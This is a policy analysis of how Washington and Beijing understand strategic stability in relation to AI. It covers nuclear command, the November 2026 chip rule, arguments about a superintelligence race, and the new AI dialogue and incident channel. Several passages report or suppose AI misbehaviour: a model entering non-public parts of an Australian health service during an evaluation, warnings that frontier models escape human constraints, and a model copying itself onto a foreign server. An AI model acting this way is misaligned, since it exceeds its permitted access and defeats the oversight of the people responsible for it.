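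The Chinese government wrote in a November 2025 white paper that military AI should help maintain strategic stability and prevent arms races, and that humans must control "all relevant weapons systems". SIPRI (2026) notes that China was returning to broader language after Xi's 2024 statement with Biden, which was more specific and concerned nuclear use. The broader language could apply to more weapons, but it is vaguer because China did not say which systems are relevant.

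China also promised in the white paper that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". If Li Bin is right about what Chinese speakers mean by an arms race, the promise rules out little beyond a bid for global dominance. In the same sentence, the government said it was advancing its "military intelligence", which here means bringing AI into its forces. The Fudan scholar Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, describes a continuing Chinese concern about "cross-domain entanglement", in which technologies from one area of warfare create risks in another.

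American writing on the subject is usually narrower. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence center, holds that only human leaders should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Lonergan (2026) likewise identifies AI in nuclear decisions as the main security risk that worries both governments. She adds that Beijing also sees AI as a possible danger to Communist Party rule, a concern that belongs to the broad meaning of stability.

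Neither side, then, wants a machine to decide on nuclear use. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy center, says governments have found it relatively easy to reject letting an algorithm launch weapons, though none has made a formal commitment. The paper argues that the effects of military AI depend more on how an organization trains its people and changes its routines than on what any one model can do. It also argues that militaries adopt AI slowly enough for agreements made now to stay useful for years.

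A rule about who makes the final decision to use nuclear weapons would not address most of what Chinese experts fear. The United States could use AI to find every Chinese launcher and still comply, as long as a president gave the order to attack. It could also comply by destroying the launchers with conventional missiles, since that would not require a decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese military writers have discussed this possibility for years. In 2021 an article in the armed forces' newspaper warned that swarms of drones could attack an opponent's nuclear forces and achieve "unilaterally assured destruction".

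Washington is unwilling to discuss these conventional and surveillance systems as nuclear matters, for practical reasons. The satellites that might find a Chinese ICBM can also find a North Korean one, or the conventional missiles that China would use in a war over Taiwan. Russia also has mobile missiles, and *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats AI and nuclear weapons as a problem involving the United States, China and Russia. A limit that reassured Beijing could therefore leave the United States less able to watch Russia and North Korea.

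Verification would be hard even if Washington agreed to a limit. Ding and Jiang point out that inspectors can look for warheads, test sites and launchers, but military AI can run on ordinary computers and change within weeks. China could count the satellites overhead but could not tell whether the software that searched their images for North Korean launchers was also searching for Chinese ones.

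## The race for advanced AI: is a lead destabilizing, or the effort to keep one?

Missile tracking and nuclear command are a small part of the competition over AI. Most of the effort goes into frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which companies build mainly to sell. American officials say their country's lead in these models keeps it safe. Chinese officials object mostly to how Washington tries to keep that lead, especially its limits on access to advanced chips, which they say damage stability.

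### The lead as a safeguard

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the most direct American case for keeping a lead in AI. In May 2026 he said Washington could hold talks with Beijing about AI because the United States was ahead. On November 20, after returning from Shenzhen, he added that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

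The claim about defense is easier to assess. Someone with a better model can find a weakness in a bank's software before an attacker with a worse one does, which gives the bank time to repair it. In May, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* measured the American lead in months, which may be enough time for that. But attackers do not have to build their own model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers linked to China had used its model Claude to run a largely autonomous espionage campaign against 30 organizations. CSIS adds that three American developers have reported "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the answers of a better one. A lead is a poor defense if rivals can use the leading models or train their own on them.

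Bessent's claim about talks does not fit China's record on nuclear weapons. For years, Chinese participants in the unofficial nuclear dialogue cited the unequal arsenals as a reason to avoid official talks, so an American lead in AI might have discouraged Beijing from talks too. But China announced an AI dialogue after the Beijing summit, before Washington issued any similar statement. That is consistent with what Bessent said, but Chinese leaders may have wanted the dialogue because AI worries them. If he is right, the talks also look fragile, since a lead of a few months could disappear before the negotiators agree on anything.

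Trump expects more from a lead than Bessent does. In July he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" and that he wanted some guardrails on AI, but as few as possible (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026).

None of this concerns strategic stability in the usual American sense. In 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed to look for ways to remove the incentive for a first strike, which did not require either to be ahead. If Trump had been talking about warheads, specialists would have recognized arms race instability, because when the leaders of two countries believe that the winner takes everything, each has a reason to respond to whatever the other builds.

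A lead could still help prevent a war, and some Americans also use "strategic stability" to mean preventing war. Chinese leaders who expected to lose to better American technology might decide not to attack Taiwan, or they might attack before the gap grew. Neither Bessent nor Trump has explained why China's leaders would be more likely to hold back.

### What Beijing objects to

China's official position allows for an American lead. When Wang Yi explained the May formula, he accepted competition within proper limits, and *People's Daily* compared such competition to a track meet. A runner in a track meet may finish far ahead, as long as nobody holds the others back. China's objection is therefore to denial, the use of law and pressure to stop another country from buying or building a technology. Shen Yi counted "technological blockades" among the new threats to stability between major powers,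 and in November Xi criticized the disruption of supply chains.

Li Bin's account of Chinese security thinking suggests a deeper objection. If Chinese analysts start by looking at situations that leave the country vulnerable, then falling behind in AI is a security problem whatever the United States intends. On this view the lead itself matters, and export controls make the problem worse by showing that Washington means to keep its lead. The controls also let China blame a shortage of chips on the US government, whereas it could blame its weakness in the nineteenth century partly on its own rulers.

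Li also wrote that Chinese calculations include the knowledge of how to build a weapon, as well as weapons already in service. The same reasoning would apply to the computing power that trains frontier models. An American company might use that power to write better office software, but a Chinese planner would see that the Pentagon could one day use it to search for missile launchers.

That is also the main American reason for the export controls. If general-purpose chips can help find launchers and submarines, selling those chips to China could help it find American submarines. It would be odd for Beijing to treat American computing power as a military danger but its own as purely civilian. A general principle against denying technology would also bind China, which limits rare earth exports.

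### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent them abroad, for example by training a model over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data center. On November 16, the day Trump left for Asia, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, released a rule against this. The bureau announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, says that the American lead makes talks possible.

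The rule took effect on November 19, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, anyone who exports advanced chips or passes them on needs a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its parent company is headquartered in China, Macau, or another country under an American arms embargo.

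"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so a Chinese company could still rent enough chips for modest work but not enough to train a frontier model. Operators cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because linked data centers count as one.

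Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert them, although many American companies operating there are exempt. The bureau loosened its controls in one respect by formally abolishing most of a Biden-era rule that would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and controlled some AI models.

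The timing probably had as much to do with Washington as with Beijing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that the Chinese executive had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators wanted tougher controls.

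China can legally buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it there, though not the company's best chips. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse such exports and began reviewing them case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. By May it had reportedly licensed sales to some Chinese companies, but Nvidia had reportedly shipped nothing because Chinese authorities were restricting purchases. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could license, and described a "paucity of orders" as Chinese companies tried to build their own.

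Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying a chip that Washington offers, which makes the complaint about denial harder to accept at face value. But this fits Li's account of vulnerability. A company that depends on American chips could lose them whenever a president changed his mind, and the November rule shows how quickly that can happen. Chinese officials may care more about ending their dependence on American chips than about getting them this year.

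### Beijing's answer

On November 17, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the same day that American practices departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and destabilized supply chains. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson promising countermeasures if the United States persisted.

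Neither ministry mentioned the May formula by name. Still, the German Marshall Fund predicted that Beijing would treat any step it disliked as a breach, and the accusation that Washington had broken the presidents' consensus is close to that. That test also includes retaliation, but there is little sign of any so far. The ministry made its threat conditional, and data centers do not need licenses for their existing Chinese customers until February, so Beijing has time to wait.

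Xi was much milder two days later. Xinhua reported that he told Trump relations had "generally maintained a stable and positive trajectory" and asked the two sides to address each other's economic concerns. The presidents may be protecting the relationship by leaving chips to their ministries. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said after the May summit that the leaders had not discussed chip controls there either. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that both sides might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade, and build trust from there.

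Whether the rule has anything to do with strategic stability depends on the definition.

| Meaning of strategic stability | Is an American lead in AI destabilizing? | Is the chip rule destabilizing? |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to use nuclear weapons first or build more of them (usual American meaning; Li's school) | Only if it threatens China's ability to retaliate | No, with the same exception |
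| No armed conflict between nuclear powers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Comprehensive stability (Men's school) | Not by itself | Yes, though progress elsewhere could outweigh it |
| Respect for China's political system and core interests (the leaders' meaning, according to Zhao), with the right to development that Wang added | Not by itself | Yes |
| The China–Russia definition of 2016 | If others see a military threat in it | Yes, if the rule counts as coercion |

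An American official who uses the narrow meaning can honestly say that the rule has no bearing on strategic stability, because it does not make Chinese missiles easier to destroy. The official might even argue that the rule helps stability by slowing Chinese work on finding American submarines. For a Chinese official who uses the comprehensive meaning, the rule matters a great deal to strategic stability because it affects trade, technology and China's prospects as a great power.

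Xi's behavior in Shenzhen shows that a broad definition of strategic stability can also make setbacks easier to accept, since a good summit and lower tariffs can make up for a new export control. The narrow definition allows no such exchange, because no trade concession would compensate for a weapon that could disarm China.

### Superintelligence and the fear of a decisive lead

Some Western researchers think that frontier AI could eventually threaten stability even in the narrow sense. They worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Trump's officials use "super intelligence", or SI, more broadly, for AI of any kind.

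In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that they attribute to Americans who want to race, and they do not try to prove either. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, AI would have to improve very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise the leader would still have to fear retaliation. The second assumption is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

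Katzke and Futerman then use these assumptions to argue against the race. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would soon leave them unable to retaliate, they would have a reason to stop it first. They might hack data centers and chip factories or strike them with conventional weapons, or even a few nuclear ones, and hope that the war stayed limited. This is close to Schelling's fear of surprise attack, except that the threat comes from a computer program instead of missiles. Katzke and Futerman make the connection by citing the 1990 American–Soviet statement, since superintelligence would undermine the survivable forces that the two governments wanted to protect.

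They accept that a rival might hold back if it did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. They consider secrecy very unlikely for a project of that size. The last exception is a problem for Bessent, because if a rival that still hopes to win has less reason to attack, a narrow American lead would be safer than a wide one. Chip controls that ended China's hopes of winning would remove one of its reasons for restraint.

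Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They begin with the same fear but expect sabotage to help keep the peace. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", a country that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to disable its project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing its data centers. That expectation should deter every country from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to make the threat more predictable, for example by settling in advance how a conflict would escalate and by building data centers away from cities.

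The two works recommend different things because they disagree about what can restrain a government. Katzke and Futerman would rely on an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections to verify it. They call the situation a "trust dilemma", in which each country would prefer mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Some invented payoffs, where higher is better, show what this involves:

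| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Your country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Your country races** | 3 | 1 |

If *q* is the chance that the other country will hold back, holding back is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 1 + 2*q*. Holding back is better once *q* is above 50 percent, so inspections could end the race by making each side confident that the other would hold back. But if winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 1 + 4*q*, which is always more than 4*q*, and each country would do better to race even if it were certain the other would hold back.

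Trump disagrees with Katzke and Futerman largely about the value of winning. They value it less than mutual restraint because a winner might first have to survive a war, might lose control of what it had built, and might give a few people so much power that its democracy failed. Trump speaks as if winning were worth more than any alternative. Inspections would not persuade a president who believed that to accept restraint, but evidence that winning was dangerous might.

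### Doubts about the premises

A decisive advantage is the easiest part of the argument to doubt. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require meeting many difficult technical conditions at once. In the earlier arithmetic about China's 600 warheads, for example, about two would still get through even if only 5 percent survived an American attack and the United States had 440 interceptors. A superintelligent system might design better sensors and interceptors within days, but the United States would still have to manufacture and launch them, and China would probably notice.

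A cyberattack on China's command network would need less hardware, but the attacker could not rehearse it on the real network without risking discovery. A president who ordered the attack would have to trust untried software completely on the first attempt, and could lose several American cities if it failed.

The argument also holds only if the leap is sudden. A lead of only months would give the United States a decisive advantage only if it could turn better models into overwhelming military power in that time. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress would not produce such an advantage. They also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of a general technological advantage, which need not involve a race. Much of the chip policy could serve that more common aim.

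There is little evidence that Chinese leaders hold the beliefs that would lead them to attack. Few Chinese writers have responded publicly to the Western argument about superintelligence and preventive war, and China's handling of the H200 chip is evidence that its leaders do not hold these beliefs. A government that expected the first country to reach superintelligence to dominate the world within a few years would probably take every good chip it could get. Beijing is instead accepting slower progress now so that it can have its own supply of chips later, which makes more sense if it expects a long competition.

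Chinese officers seem to treat American companies' achievements as a measure of national power. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The writers treated a private company's capabilities as an extension of the American state's. Beijing might therefore see a government project in what Washington regards as a commercial race.

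Sabotage is also a less reliable deterrent than nuclear retaliation. A government knows when a nuclear weapon has exploded, but AI improves gradually, and no single model would clearly mark the point at which a rival had to act. The rival could attack too early and cause a needless crisis, or wait until an attack would no longer work. The United States might also retaliate for an attack on its data centers by doing far more than attacking China's. Patell and Guest note that researchers differ greatly on how likely a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and his coauthors near the high end.

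These objections make a deliberate war over superintelligence look unlikely, but they do less to rule out an arms race driven by fear. As with missile defense, a weapon that would not work can still cause one if the other side thinks it might work. China could respond by building more missiles or by putting them on higher alert, and either would reduce stability in the narrow sense, even if no one attacked a data center.

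### Could Washington reassure Beijing?

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep its lead while making it less frightening. Under what they call restraint, Washington would commit not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if AI gave it the power to do so. It could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models, or limit who in the government could use the most powerful systems.

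A promise that the United States makes today would be hard to trust because it would have to bind a much more powerful United States later, when breaking it might bring enormous gains and few penalties. Some of the country's leaders would have been replaced by then, and power might have changed those who remained. Chinese officials have shown similar distrust of American assurances about missile defense, which each new president has been free to revise.

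Because Chinese leaders would be uncertain about the threat, an American promise of restraint would not have to be fully believable to make attacking American data centers look worse than holding off. To justify an attack, they would have to fear that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was about to get one, and that it would use it to threaten China's survival. If they put the chance of each at 50 percent, assuming the ones before it were true, the overall chance would be 12.5 percent. A promise that cut the last figure to 25 percent would halve the overall chance to about 6 percent.

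Export controls complicate this kind of reassurance. If Washington promised never to abuse its lead while working to make that lead permanent, a Chinese leader would have some reason to discount the promise. American officials could reply that the controls are defensive and that they do not want to cut China off. Bessent said in November that the United States wanted only to "de-risk". With either reply, they would be asking Beijing to judge the policy by its intentions, as Beijing has asked Washington to judge China's nuclear buildup.

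### A shared fear of losing control

Some Chinese warnings about advanced AI now closely resemble those of Western safety researchers. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

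The essay appeared in a party journal and is not official policy. It also suits China's diplomacy, since other countries may be more sympathetic to Chinese calls for global rules if they worry about runaway AI. But Xi raised the same concern with Trump in Shenzhen, when he asked for more coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two countries can share this fear without agreeing on what strategic stability means.

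On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. A reporter in Ireland asked Trump about the idea the next day. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports his answer that the United States was ahead: "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that winning would help deal with the risks.

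He may be right about some risks, because a country with better models could repair its networks sooner. But if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, the leading country would probably be the first to build one it could not control, and chip restrictions on its rival would not protect it.

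## What has been agreed on AI, and whether it needs a shared definition

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

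Biden and Xi agreed on one point when they met in Peru that November. In the American account, which Lonergan quotes, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's account included the same point. Beijing had suspended nuclear talks four months earlier, so the presidents reached this agreement while their arms control diplomats were not meeting.

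### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

The next official talks grew out of the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reported in July that the two governments were looking for ways to reduce the risks from each other's frontier models. Bessent had said Washington could hold the talks because it was ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

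Shortly before Xi's state visit in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan writes that American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the two sides held their first AI dialogue under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Trade and finance officials therefore started the dialogue, although much of it concerns security.

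At the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They gave few details. On October 8 a reporter asked the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs when the dialogue's first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department but did not name it.

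Trump's cabinet members gave different impressions of how far the talks had come. On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Rubio told reporters that the two sides had talked "at a technical level" but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

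It is unclear whether the round promised for November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, and officials may have counted that as the round. But by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate meeting or published any results. Five days after the summit, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article by Gilad Abiri (2026) for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the round as due in November. The main new result on AI from Shenzhen was an understanding about military decisions, which Bessent announced on November 20.

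### One agreement in two wordings

The White House said in September that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, uses only "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting uses both terms, with Xi speaking of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence.

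| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI; next exchange by November | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI; next round in November |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomous SI in major military actions | AI "always remains under human control" |

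The difference in name matters little as long as Trump's officials use SI for AI of any kind. But a future administration could take SI to mean only AI far beyond human ability, and say that the incident channel does not cover ordinary models. Chinese officials could interpret "AI" broadly enough to include deepfakes that damage public trust.

The two sides' statements differ more on human control. In one interview, quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in several ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He then summed up the agreement by saying that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

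These wordings could have very different consequences. Suppose a commander sends 200 drones to destroy an enemy's air defenses and lets their software choose the targets. This would be acceptable under Bessent's summary, because a human started the operation, but not under a rule that humans must take part in every military decision. Under the Chinese wording, the answer depends on what "control" means. It might be enough that the commander could recall the drones, or he might have to approve each target.

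Xinhua did not mention military decisions when it reported Xi's remarks on human control. This does not prove that Xi rejected what Bessent described, since China's government had written in its 2025 white paper that humans must control all relevant weapons systems. But without a common text, Beijing could later deny that it had promised anything so specific. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

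The 2024 statement covers much less, but it is firmer because both governments published it and it concerns a single decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, that only a few people can make.

### When would either side send a warning?

Loose wording is a more serious problem for the incident channel, because officials may have to decide within minutes whether to use it. Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has said publicly which incidents count, who would staff the channel, or how the other side should respond to a warning.

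An incident from June 2026 illustrates the difficulty. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington might have decided that the harm was too small to justify a warning. Chinese officials would still have found an American company's model inside a government system and wanted an explanation.

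The two sides may also have different incidents in mind. Before the September talks, American officials wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The most detailed Chinese agenda for November, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), focuses mainly on models that escape or get out of control.

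They wanted the two countries to first agree on what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control. Without that, they wrote, further coordination would be impossible. The governments would then have to decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen if one of them failed to report. They also wanted more countries to have a say in governing AI. This agenda is their own, so it is only indirect evidence of what Beijing wants. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told them that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November.

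Reporting every incident would not solve the problem. Suppose American developers have 1,000 incidents a year in which a model does something unauthorized, and five of these could look to Beijing like an attack. If Washington reported all 1,000, Chinese officials would receive almost three reports a day, and only one in 200 would matter. If Washington reported only the 20 that did the most damage, it might leave out some of the five, because an intrusion can do no damage and still look like preparation for war.

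A channel with an unclear threshold could even make a crisis worse, because the two sides would draw different conclusions from silence. Suppose Chinese officials find an American model in a power company's network and think there is a 50 percent chance that Washington sent it deliberately. They believe that Washington would warn them of 80 percent of accidental intrusions, but suspect that it would also pass off 20 percent of its deliberate attacks as accidents. If they receive a warning, they should lower their estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack to 20 percent, but after silence they should raise it to 80 percent.

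Now suppose Washington has set a higher threshold than Beijing realizes and reports only 20 percent of such accidents. It would then be silent equally often after an accident and after an attack, so Beijing could learn nothing from silence and should keep its estimate of the chance of an attack at 50 percent. Chinese officials who did not know this would still raise the estimate to 80 percent, which would leave them more suspicious than if the channel had never existed.

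According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche gave a similar warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to send a notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack. To avoid this, they would need to agree on what an incident is, but not on what strategic stability means.

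### Beijing's link to strategic stability

The Chinese government has nevertheless connected AI to strategic stability. On September 28, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue "integral to the vision" of a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Scholars had begun to make the connection in May, when Fudan University (2026) published a commentary arguing that the Beijing summit had moved AI into a more practical framework for "bilateral strategic dialogue".

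This link could protect the AI talks. Both presidents have praised the formula, so their officials have a reason to produce results under it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

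But according to Wang Yi, the formula also depends on how Washington handles Taiwan. If the United States approved a large arms sale to the island, Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue and argue that Washington had already damaged the broader relationship. The AI dialogue is also part of the trade talks, so a new tariff dispute could interrupt it.

China has kept discussing AI with the United States during some disputes. Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI's security risks two days after Beijing condemned the new chip rule, and the Geneva talks went ahead while China was declining another nuclear consultation. China may value talks on AI more than talks on its nuclear arsenal, perhaps because it has less to hide about AI or more to learn. A major dispute over Taiwan would be more likely to stop the AI talks.

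### Does agreement have to wait?

A pessimist could argue that these arrangements will achieve little until the two governments settle what strategic stability means. The argument has three premises:

1. Governments restrain only conduct that both of them consider destabilizing.
2. Washington and Beijing judge what is destabilizing by different definitions.
3. Those definitions lead to different verdicts on most AI competition.

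If all three premises were true, the two governments would have very little to agree on, but each premise is weaker than it looks.

Governments can support the same restraint for different reasons, without accepting or even knowing each other's. Washington might want human control over nuclear weapons because software makes mistakes, while Beijing might want it because the Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces.

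The United States and China can also exchange restraints that only one of them considers necessary. For example, American officers might dislike underwater drones that follow their missile submarines, and Chinese officers might dislike software that tracks their mobile launchers. Each country could give up something it considered harmless to get the restraint it wanted. Such a bargain would be very hard to verify, but a shared definition of strategic stability would not make verification easier.

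In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. They had this rule for 19 years before their 1990 joint statement on strategic stability gave them an agreed statement of what made the whole relationship stable. This is a useful precedent for AI, but a serious AI incident is much harder to recognize than a nuclear explosion, so Washington and Beijing have more to settle before a notification rule for AI can work.

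Agreeing for different reasons causes trouble when something unforeseen happens. If the United States used AI to aim conventional missiles at China's silos, it would not break the 2024 statement, but a Chinese official who thought the statement was meant to protect each side's deterrent would feel cheated. AI changes quickly, so such surprises will probably be common. The two governments would need to meet often to deal with them, which is an argument against waiting.

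The claim that the two countries define strategic stability differently is mostly true of their leaders but less true of their specialists. Li Bin uses the narrow meaning, as do Ding and Jiang in their work on AI. On the American side, Rubio used the term broadly when he applied it to the end of a trade war. Agreement among nuclear specialists did little to move Beijing toward official talks, and agreement among AI specialists could have as little effect.

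The difference may still matter less for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. The negotiators, Bessent and He, are economic officials, and they do not have to settle a dispute in nuclear theory before deciding who should call whom if a model escapes human control.

Both governments fear losing control of AI and worry about its misuse. According to the Chinese account that Lonergan quotes, the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". If a terrorist group used a model to design a virus, both governments would consider that dangerous, whichever definition of stability they used.

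The two governments would agree less about other kinds of misuse. Bessent complains that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, so the culprits Washington has in mind may be in China. Beijing also sees AI as a possible danger to Communist Party rule, so a Chinese official could call it misuse if dissidents wrote political leaflets with an American model, and Washington would not help to prevent that.

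The premise is strongest on access to technology. On November 16 a reporter asked Mao Ning of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups. But China is building its own groups. According to Asia Times, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July.

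A common definition would do little to settle this dispute, because the two governments want different things. If Xi adopted the narrow American meaning, he would have to stop calling chip controls a threat to strategic stability, but Chinese companies would still need the computing power and he would still want Washington to lift the controls. If Trump adopted the broad Chinese meaning, he would still want to win the AI race.

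Much of the AI competition between the United States and China is beyond agreement for now, but the lack of a shared definition of strategic stability is not the main reason. Waiting for one would delay the agreements that do not need it and would probably bring the two governments no closer to the hardest ones.

### Definitions, confidence-building or ambiguity

Yuyuan Tantian wants to settle the main terms early, as Zhu recommended for nuclear talks. Unofficial groups have begun some of this work for AI. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University, for example, have compiled a glossary of AI terms. A glossary can prevent translation mistakes and show officials where they disagree.

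But agreeing on definitions could take a long time. In the Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue, basic terms took four or five years, and developers now release important new AI models every few months. A government that wanted no limits could also keep the talks focused on definitions indefinitely while appearing cooperative.

Officials could save time by agreeing on examples of events that would require a warning, even if the two sides could not agree on a general definition of "major risk". The list might include a model that copies itself onto a server in the other country, an AI-directed intrusion into a nuclear command network, and the theft of a model that can plan major cyberattacks. Officials could add to the list after each new incident.

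Lonergan suggests judging the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps, such as notification, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. She does not consider them arms control. They would not restrain AI development or change the balance of AI power, and they include no enforcement or verification. She argues that both countries want AI's military advantages but fear some of its risks. Confidence-building measures suit these mixed motives because neither country has to give up the advantages.

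Several proposals would build on the September arrangements:

- Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes cites, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that would not reveal sensitive details.
- Abiri wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.
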